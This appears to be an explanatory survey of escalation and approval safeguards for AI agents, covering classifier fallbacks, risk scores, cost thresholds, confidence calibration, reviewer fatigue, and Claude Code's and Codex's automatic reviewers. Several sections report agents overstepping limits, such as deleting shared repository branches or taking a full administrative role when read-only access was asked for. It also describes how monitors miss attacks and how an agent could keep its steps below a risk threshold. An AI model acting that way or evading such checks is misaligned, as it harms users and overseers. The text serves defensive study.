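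Some of the blocked requests really are dangerous, so a fallback rate is also not an error rate, though Anthropic admits that many of the blocked requests are harmless. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests.

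The cybersecurity safeguards became stricter at first. The classifier that Anthropic introduced when it restored Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest, and cybersecurity is not one of them.

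Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its check has two stages. On every request, a probe examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe flags something, a second model evaluates the input and output. This is also a cascade, because the more expensive check runs only when the cheaper one flags something.

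### Objections to a hidden limit

Anthropic promised to tell users about fallbacks on cybersecurity and biology, but it initially planned, according to Fable 5's system card, to limit the model's effectiveness without notifying users on requests about building frontier language models. It defended the restriction to Fortune (2026) as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

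Some researchers objected to the restriction itself. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the goal was to slow AI's self-improvement, the lab with the best model should stop using it for such work and let everyone else have it. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. A hidden limit is especially troublesome for researchers, who could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

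Anthropic apologized within days of the launch ("We made the wrong tradeoff") and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the visibility but wrote that dropping the restriction would have been much better.

An on-screen notice of a model switch does little when an agent runs without a user. Evaluators who tested Fable 5 in Claude Code had to search the logs to find which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered, because the tool recorded the switch as a separate event. Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation until someone edits the request or picks another model.

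On the API, fallback is off unless a developer configures it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how to set it up on Anthropic's servers or in the developer's own program. If fallback is off, a blocked request returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with a field that gives the reason the model stopped. A harness that checks only for error codes would miss the block.

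## How does a policy decide when to escalate?

Escalation means holding a step until a person or another model has decided on it. A policy needs to catch harmful steps without escalating so often that it slows the work and wears out human reviewers. Most policies escalate based on the type of action, the amount at stake, a risk score for the session, or an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong.

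### Fixed tiers

A company can sort actions into tiers in advance and give each tier a fixed response. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many servers. The response also depends on whether the agent is working in production, which is the live system, or in staging, which is a copy for testing.

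| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose, such as drafting a change | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Act, such as restarting an application | automatic | notify a person | approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting an application | approval | approval | denied |

Drafting is automatic even in production because a person reviews the draft before it takes effect. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends giving the agent a "propose" version of every "act" tool, so it can prepare most changes without waiting.

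If a production change needs approval, the gateway holds the call and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the effect. The approval covers only that call and expires. An example policy from Kaptein and colleagues is looser, flagging any external action by a high-risk agent unless the agent's path already contains a human approval. As written, one approval would satisfy the policy for every later external action in the task.

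Tiers need no estimates and are easy to audit, but they are crude. Restarting a little-used internal page and restarting the checkout service get the same treatment if both are in production. People can also make mistakes when they turn tiers into code. Podala Narasimha's sample code has a rule that allows restarts in production with approval but no rule for restarts in development, so the default denies them, although the paper's table makes them automatic. The mistake is on the safe side, and the paper presents its code only as an illustration and reports no measurements.

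The same design includes a circuit breaker, which escalates based on the results of earlier actions rather than the type of action. Suppose an agent keeps restarting an application whose real problem is a faulty database. After several failed repairs, or a change that brings no improvement, the breaker stops the agent and hands the incident to a person. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they don't require an attacker.

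### Value thresholds

The shop's rule for refunds above $100 is a value threshold. Cheng and colleagues include a value threshold for large payments in their sample policies and classify it as a "hard" rule, which always blocks or escalates. Their rule for trading volatile stocks is "soft", so it only adds a warning that may affect a later assessment.

Companies can combine a value threshold with other conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this rule:

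escalate if chance of success < minimum, **or** the action is irreversible, **or** cost > the agent's own spending limit

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) includes a rule for bank transactions that uses "and" instead, escalating a transaction if the amount exceeds $1 million and the risk score exceeds 0.7. This rule would let through a $5 million transaction with a score of 0.6. The "or" rule, with the same $1 million limit, would hold even a routine $1.1 million payment to a long-standing supplier. The "or" rule is safer but creates more work for reviewers.

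### A score that builds up

In Omnigent, a company decides how many points each action adds to a session's risk score. Zaharia and colleagues suggest a point or two for a routine tool call and far more for opening a highly confidential document. Once the score crosses a threshold, actions such as sending an email or sharing a file need the user's approval.

Suppose a company assigns 1 point to a routine call, 10 to a web search and 50 to a highly confidential document, with a threshold of 60. These numbers are invented:

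| Step | Score before | Decision | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0 | allow | 1 |
| Email the customer | 1 | allow | 2 |
| Open a highly confidential document | 2 | allow | 52 |
| Search the web | 52 | allow | 62 |
| Email the customer | 62 | ask | 62 |

The two emails could be identical, but by the second one the agent has handled both confidential material and untrusted web pages.

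A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show why a session is risky. In this example, 61 routine calls would also push the score over the threshold, so a long, harmless session would generate approval requests. But an agent could search the web, pick up a planted instruction, look up a customer's record and email it to the attacker, and the score before the email would be only 11. A rule against that combination of steps would catch the attack, so a risk score works better alongside such rules than in place of them.

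A score can be more complex than a simple sum. The monitoring company Sematext rates sessions from 0 to 100. One or two critical events raise the score sharply, while many low-risk events rarely bring it near the top. This avoids many false alarms in long sessions. Sematext uses the score in reports and to send alerts.

An agent might also learn to stay below a threshold. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. They think it reasonable to assume current agents don't plan this way, but call the assumption fragile. A running total of the scores makes this strategy harder within one session, but doesn't help if the agent can spread the steps over several sessions.

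### When is asking worth the cost?

All of these methods need a threshold, and the right one depends on how harmful mistakes are and how disruptive interruptions are. If a step has a probability p of causing a loss L, the expected loss from letting it through is p·L.

If the policy asks a reviewer, there are three costs:

- The reviewer's time and the delay cost c.
- The reviewer catches only a share d of harmful steps, so an expected loss of (1 − d)·p·L remains.
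- The reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of harmless steps. Each refusal loses work worth V, so the expected cost is f·(1 − p)·V.

Asking is cheaper than not asking if

c + (1 − d)·p·L + f·(1 − p)·V < p·L

Subtracting (1 − d)·p·L from both sides gives the rule:

**ask if d·p·L > c + f·(1 − p)·V**

The left side is the loss that the reviewer is expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of involving the reviewer. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

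p* = (c + f·V) ÷ (d·L + f·V)

Suppose a transfer could lose $20,000. A review costs $5, the reviewer catches 70% of harmful transfers and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, and each wrong refusal costs $50. Then p* = 6 ÷ 14,001, or about 0.043%. The policy should escalate the transfer if the chance that it is harmful is more than about 1 in 2,300.

None of these figures comes from a real company, and the result changes a great deal with them:

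| Illustrative case | Break-even probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.043% |
| A review costs $50 instead of $5 | 0.36% |
| The reviewer catches 10% of harmful steps instead of 70% | 0.30% |
| The possible loss is $140 instead of $20,000 | 6.1% |

The last row shows why value thresholds make sense. If large and small payments are equally likely to be wrong, checking a large one prevents more loss for the same cost. The formula also shows that, with these costs, holding a $100 refund is worthwhile only if more than about 8.5% of such refunds are wrong. The shop's limit is probably too low unless its reviews cost much less than $5 each.

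This formula comes from Chow's reject rule, which the computer scientist C. K. Chow developed for machines that recognize printed characters. Under the rule, a machine should decline to classify a character and leave it to a person if its chance of error is greater than the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule for language models. A model should act on its own only if its probability of being right is at least

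1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

Their formula counts only the human's labor as the cost of asking, which in effect assumes a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0). In the $20,000 example, this assumption lowers the break-even probability of harm to 0.025%.

### Can an agent estimate its own chance of error?

The formula is only useful if someone can estimate p. The easiest way is to ask the agent how confident it is, but the answer has to be calibrated, so that when the agent says 90%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

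Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote a solution, then a second agent based on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Chance of rating a random success above a random failure |
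|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Guessing would score 50% in the last column, so the estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Across the models, 72% of the failed solutions received an estimate of at least 70%. A policy that escalated only solutions with estimates below 70% would have missed all of these failures.

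The reviewing agents did better when told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This cut the share of failures rated at 70% or more to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates for correct solutions about as much as for wrong ones, so a policy could get the same effect by raising its threshold. With the other two models, estimates fell more for wrong solutions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

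Tracking an agent's confidence during a task was no more helpful. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones. A policy that escalated when confidence dropped would mostly have responded to how far along the task was. The experiment was small and used models from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

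Other studies also find overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that evidence-gathering tools such as web search systematically make agents more overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three methods of asking agents for their confidence, and in all three the stated confidence exceeded the success rate. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but cannot serve as probabilities without recalibration.

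A ranking can be enough if the number of reviews is fixed. If the shop's staff can check 20 refunds a day, the policy can send them the 20 with the lowest confidence, and it doesn't need the exact probability of error for each. But Kaddour and colleagues' results suggest the ranking may be poor on difficult tasks.

Stated confidence has two further problems as a safety control. In these studies, it refers to the agent's chance of succeeding at its task, not its chance of doing harm. An agent might be rightly confident that it can delete a database. An attacker could also plant an instruction telling the agent to report 99% confidence.

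An agent's probability estimates can also be too coarse. In the $20,000 example, the policy should escalate unless the step is at least 99.957% likely to be harmless. An agent that answers in whole percentages cannot distinguish 99.9%, which calls for a review, from 99.99%, which does not.

### Do models ask at the right time?

A policy can let the agent decide when to escalate instead of relying on a confidence score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this decision. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers considered a comment toxic. Each case included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

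All the models escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher, but they differed widely in how much accuracy they required. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. For two other models it was above 100%, so they would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right. Replacing one model with another can therefore change how often an agent escalates, even if the prompt stays the same.

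Without the accuracy statement, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they overestimated it in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

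The study also tested whether instructions help. With an error four times as costly as a question, a model should escalate if its accuracy is below 75%. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the right choice between acting and escalating:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the relative costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
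| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on a type of task that was not in its training. When they removed the accuracy statement, its score fell to about 84% because it made up an accuracy figure. It had learned to apply the formula but not to estimate the probability the formula needs. A company could use ordinary software to calculate and compare the costs.

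An agent may also need to ask because it lacks information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds facts that agents need and measures whether they notice what is missing as they work. It finds that agents rarely ask at the right time. Its score rewards necessary questions and penalizes needless ones, since using an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Training on this score improved a 32-billion-parameter model, so the skill appears to be learnable.

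An agent can escalate to a stronger model instead of a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold at which a weaker model should hand over its task, based on signs of uncertainty in its output. In simulations, the method failed when the weaker model's estimates were badly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether the signs of uncertainty from current models are accurate enough for the method to work.

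### Using a separate classifier

A policy can have another model assess each step instead of relying on the agent's self-assessment. In Claude Code's "auto mode", classifiers handle approvals in place of the user. Anthropic introduced it partly because of "overeager" actions, in which the model went beyond what the user intended. In one case, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository.

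The classifier works in two stages. The blog gu-log (2026) summarizes Anthropic's tests:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage rightly flagged. The 17% figure represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

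The formula shows why even an imperfect classifier can be valuable. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the costs are the same as in the $20,000 example. Without a classifier, p is 0.1% for every action. This is above the break-even point of 0.043%, so the policy should ask about everything. Now suppose that a classifier with Anthropic's error rates checks 100,000 actions:

| Classifier's result | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm |
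|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| Not flagged | 17 | 99,500 | 0.017% |

The policy now needs to escalate only 483 actions, because the probability of harm for the rest is below the break-even point. The benefit depends on how common harm is. If one action in 300 were harmful, the unflagged actions would have a 0.057% probability of harm, which is above the break-even point, and the policy should again escalate all of them.

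### Where the formula can mislead

A company rarely has enough data to know p. At a rate of 0.043%, it would see about ten harmful steps in 23,000. It would need about 7,000 steps with no harm at all to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.043%. A shop that pays 100 refunds a day would need more than two months to collect that many, and the result might not hold if the model changed or a determined attacker appeared.

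Someone also has to label which past steps were harmful. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that such data is expensive because each example requires a full run of the agent and a human evaluation. Kaptein and colleagues, whose framework depends on violation probabilities, call calibration their central open problem.

Risk scores can't replace this data because their points are not probabilities. A session with 60 points isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one with 30. A company could calibrate the score by grouping past sessions by their points and counting how many in each group led to harm. Until it does, its threshold is a judgment about when to be careful, and the company can't use the formula to determine whether a threshold of 60 is better than one of 40.

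The reviewer's accuracy, d, also depends on how often the policy escalates. In a test described by Hyrax, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the $20,000 example, this decline would raise the break-even probability from 0.18% to 0.60%. A company that lowers its threshold to be safer may therefore get less protection from each review. The formula treats every request separately, so it leaves out how each extra request reduces accuracy in later reviews. A threshold somewhat above the calculated value, or a limit on the number of requests per reviewer, would allow for this.

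### Should the model apply the rules itself?

A company can write its escalation rules into the prompt and leave the model to apply them, or have a program apply them. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, of the bank Santander's AI lab, compared these approaches in May 2026. They generated 300 artificial banking cases, including credit applications and fraud alerts. Each case had an amount, a risk score, a measure of how complete the information was, and sometimes warning flags. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each one.

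In one version, the model only had a written policy. In the other, the researchers added "gates", which are fixed rules outside the model. For example:

| Condition | Forced decision |
|---|---|
| Amount above $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
| Possible insider dealing | Escalate |
| Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| Information less than 15% complete | Defer |

The second version included three other mechanisms. A program checked that the model's reasons were long and varied enough, and escalated the case if they repeatedly failed this check. A second mechanism generated several candidate decisions for the model to choose from, and a third protected the random numbers used in the process from manipulation.

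The researchers ran both versions under normal conditions and under three kinds of stress, such as missing information, for a total of 2,400 decisions:

| Measure | Written policy | With gates and other mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, normal conditions | 42.2% | 90.9% |
| Deferrals without useful reasons, normal conditions | 27.3% | 7.4% |
| Decisions that changed when the case was reworded | 33.3% | 26.0% |
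| Correct decisions, missing information | 33.1% | 38.8% |

The reasons given for a deferral matter because the person who receives the case has to work out what to do with it. A reason such as the "complexity of the situation" is not useful if it leaves out which document is missing.

The improvement in deferrals is weaker evidence than it looks. When a gate defers a case, the reasons come from a template, and the researchers gave all of these deferrals a perfect score. Of the deferrals that the model wrote itself in the second version, about 41% still lacked useful reasons, no better than before. The overall difference under normal conditions was also not statistically significant, because the model with only a written policy deferred few cases.

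The gain of 48.7 percentage points in correct decisions is large, but its cause is unclear. The gates decided 32.7% of the cases, so they can account for at most 32.7 points of the gain. The researchers switched off the other mechanisms one at a time, but did not report how this affected the share of correct decisions. They also used fixed thresholds to define the correct answers, which favors a system that applies fixed thresholds to the same data.

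The experiment supports using software for conditions that software can test exactly, such as an amount above $1 million. It provides less evidence about ambiguous cases, which made up about 60% of the sample and were mostly left to the model. All the results come from artificial cases and one model released in 2024, and a newer model might follow the written policy more reliably.

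## Who answers an escalation, and how good are the answers?

An escalated step waits for an answer from a person or another model. Both make mistakes, and in the largest test described below, people missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Even a correct answer can do harm if the system applies it to a different step.

### From the held call to the answer

Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes agents shows the whole procedure. In the example, an alert reports a rise in errors in a live checkout service:

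1. One agent, which can only read, goes through the recent logs and writes a summary.
2. A second agent uses the summary to plan a repair and proposes restarting the service.
3. The gateway's policy requires approval for restarts in production, so the gateway holds the call.
4. The engineer on duty checks the requester, reason, arguments and preview, and approves the call.
5. The gateway forwards the call, and Kubernetes checks it again under its own rules before restarting anything.
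6. A single log links the alert, the proposal, the approval and the change.

Because of the second check in step 5, the engineer's approval cannot override a ban. The sample policy refuses outright any request to reduce a service to zero running copies, so no engineer can approve such a request by mistake.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is a step a policy can call for, not a complete control. The policy still has to specify when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what the approval allows.

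### What one approval covers

After an approval, the agent's model may write the call again with different details. If an employee approves a $140 refund to one customer but the system records only "refund approved", the agent could then issue a refund with a different amount or recipient.

To prevent this, Podala Narasimha's gateway stores a hash of the tool and its arguments with each approval. A call may run only if

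hash(tool, arguments) = approved hash **and** current time ≤ expiry time

A refund of $141 would produce a different hash and need a new approval. The expiry time is necessary because circumstances change. If someone approves a refund in the morning and a colleague pays the customer by hand at noon, the approved refund should no longer go through that evening.

A hash and an expiry time don't prevent an agent from repeating an identical refund before the approval expires. If the gateway holds one call and releases it once, each approval covers one payment anyway. In Dogwood, AWS's language for rules about past events, the agent has to retry the call after the approval, so the company needs a rule that makes each approval usable only once. AWS documents one. It permits a transfer if an approval occurred in the past hour and no transfer has completed since:

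| Sequence | Decision on the last transfer |
|---|---|
| Approval, transfer | allow |
| Approval, transfer, transfer | deny |
| Approval, transfer, new approval, transfer | allow |

A failed transfer doesn't use up the approval, so the agent can try again. However, the example only illustrates the pattern, since a balance lookup by the agent stands in for the approval and the rule doesn't compare accounts or amounts. In another example, AWS permits a sale of shares only if there was an approval for the same stock in the past hour. That rule ties the approval to an argument, but the approval stays valid for the full hour, so the agent can make more than one sale. A company that wants single-use approvals tied to specific arguments has to combine the two conditions and compare every argument that matters.

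Strict binding adds work because any change to the call requires another approval. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in an email, someone has to approve the email again. A company could instead let employees approve a narrow range, such as one refund of up to $150 to a named customer within ten minutes. This avoids some repeat requests, and software can still check exactly whether a call falls within the approved range.

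### How products ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products ask a person to approve steps while the agent is running, but only four of the plugins and the designs in five of the papers do. Sixteen products let people limit which tools, files or networks an agent can reach, and 14 let them write rules for it. The product counts are approximate because they rely on public documentation and because one researcher classified most of the material, with only spot checks by another.

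The products differ in how much they show the reviewer. Some show only a prompt to allow or reject an action. By default, Claude Code shows the text of the command, which helps only reviewers who can understand it. Other requests include an explanation of the risk, a file before and after the change, or the agent's plan. Wang and colleagues find that the most informative displays are for file edits and whole plans. Requests to run a single command are much more common and usually show the least.

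The survey also compares ways of asking less often:

| Method | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the answer ("always allow") | Claude Code | Each click permanently widens what the agent may do |
| Approve everything inside a sandbox | Codex | Protection depends on the sandbox's settings |
| Approve a plan instead of each step | Devin | The reviewer sees less detail |
| Grant permission for a whole session | GitHub's Copilot CLI | One decision covers steps that nobody has seen yet |
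| Ask only about risky steps | RTBAS, a research system | No product in the survey used it |

A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach. According to the survey, Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. RTBAS stopped every targeted attack in its designers' experiments and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%.

Claude Code and Codex now both have modes in which a model's approval is enough for many actions to run. The survey's account of products that ask only about risky steps is already dated, as is its claim that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe.

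### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the company's earlier figure of 93%. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow every command, and many others allow any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

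Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the figure alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users do push back on some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But they may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

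A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behavior it measured. While each tester worked with Claude Code in a test environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

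In this study, cited in the previous section, refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to 5% as testers saw more prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. The two groups are different, but the comparison suggests that testers who had seen many prompts barely distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. The testers' refusal rate for harmless commands would settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

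There are reasons to expect better results elsewhere. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and an engineer who approves three production changes a week can give each one more attention than someone who answers 50 prompts in an afternoon. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic reviewer. But even if the detection rate were several times higher in real work, people would still miss many dangerous commands.

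Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model rated the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may be more likely to keep manual approval on.

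### Fatigue, missing information and missing time

Even a reviewer without approval fatigue may answer badly because they lack the information to judge a request or the time to use it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who faces a long block of text under time pressure may approve the request without properly assessing it.

The testers missed more dangerous commands as the session went on, as fatigue would predict. But they missed about 83% even early on, so fatigue within the session probably wasn't the only cause. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, cared little about a test project, or not understood the commands. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't vary what the testers saw or how long they had to decide.

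The session-length figures may partly reflect differences between testers, since Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned them to see few or many prompts. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50.

Reviewers need enough information to judge a request, however few prompts they see. Suppose the shop's agent asks an employee to approve a $140 refund. The employee can see the customer, the order and the amount, but not that the agent has just read an attachment from a stranger. A contextual policy may have escalated the refund because of that attachment, so the request should mention it. Kaptein and colleagues add that an approval covers only the proposed action, while an earlier step may already have broken a rule.

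Reviewers lack time partly because they get so many requests. Anthropic says the prompts can require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At one minute each, 200 careful decisions would take more than three hours. A developer who has only 20 minutes can spend six seconds on each, no matter how alert they are or how good the preview is. The company then needs more reviewers or fewer requests.

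### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews a step

Auto mode, the classifier system from the previous section, became the default in August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the classifier. Fixed rules allow the agent to read and search files, and to edit files within the project, where version control lets the user review changes later. Users' own narrow permissions also apply, but auto mode sets aside very broad ones because they would let the riskiest commands run unchecked.

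The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions would appear there. The engineer in the Kubernetes example, by contrast, sees the reason given for the request.

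In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen version also has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up, so it checks for evidence that the user authorized the action. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job could belong to someone else. By default, the classifier trusts only the user's current code repository, and a company has to list any other systems it considers its own.

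A refusal normally goes back to the agent, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked it because the role went far beyond the request. A tired reviewer could easily have missed the problem, since Claude was doing roughly what the user had asked.

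### How Codex's Auto-review works

OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a separate agent, instead of the user, reviews requests for approval. The sandbox and its limits stay the same.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that the reviewing agent receives the planned action and recent context. According to OpenAI, it considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer, whose only job is to decide whether the action should run, because the main agent is trained to complete its task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle.

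OpenAI says that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives, and Codex often finds a safer method after a refusal. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that a circuit breaker keeps the agent from running into repeated refusals.

Codex's reviewer has a 99% approval rate, higher than the 97% for Claude Code's users. Neither rate alone proves carelessness, because that depends on how many of the approved actions were harmful.

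### The Decision Gate experiment

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a cheaper kind of reviewer on customer-service agents. Its system, JevAct, checks a step only if it would change a record or end the attempt to help the customer. Before the trial, a language model turns the company's written policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. If the agent then proposes to cancel a flight, the check works as follows:

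1. A program tests facts in the records, such as whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours.
2. A second model, Kev-27B, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the cancellation. It gives a probability of "yes", and the system counts the answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less.
3. If either part finds a violation, the system discards the proposal and tells the agent what was wrong so that it can try again.

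Kev-27B's reviews are cheap because it doesn't write any text. The estimated cost was about 0.2 cents per task, compared with about 2 cents when GPT-4.1 answered the same questions.

For record changes, the agent gets two chances to revise, and its next proposal then runs unchecked. This rule prevents the gate from blocking a task forever and suits an experiment about reliability. A company that wanted a safeguard would instead have to hold the step until a person reviewed it.

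The experiment included a useful comparison, a placebo that sent every proposed change back once without checking it. The figures are for GPT-4.1 as the agent, with one attempt at each of 50 airline tasks:

| Check before each change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Placebo | 50.0% |
| Kev-27B's questions only | 57.1% |
| Programs only | 68.0% |
| Programs and Kev-27B | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary code. Adding Kev-27B to the programs raised the score by four percentage points, or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The placebo shows that a second attempt alone didn't help GPT-4.1. But another agent, gpt-oss-120b, seems to have benefited from trying again rather than from the reviewer's judgment, because sending back every change, or changes chosen at random, improved its results as much as the full gate did.

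Across eight agents, the share of telephone-support tasks solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The gate's main purpose on these tasks was to stop agents from giving up too early, which has little to do with preventing harm. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer (−1.8 points, 95% confidence interval −7.9 to 4.4).

### How often model reviewers are wrong

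A reviewer can approve a step that it should refuse or refuse one that it should approve. The table sets the previous section's rates for auto mode, in the second row, beside results from other tests:

| Reviewer and test | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, the commands shown to the testers | 11% of 1,053 | not reported |
| Auto mode, real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 overeager actions | 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls |
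| Auto mode, attacks by Apollo Research | 7% | not reported |
| Kev-27B, proposed airline changes | 68% of 101 | 1.3% of 159 |

On the same commands, auto mode missed 11% and the testers missed 86.4%. Auto mode's detection rate also stayed flat as sessions got longer. However, these commands were clearly dangerous. Auto mode missed more of the real overeager actions, which are probably closer to what a reviewer sees in practice.

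In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier noticed the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the shared history. When a person approves an action, a hash can identify what the approval covers, but the classifier has to infer what the user agreed to from a conversation.

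Auto mode's reviewer, a classifier, improved after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

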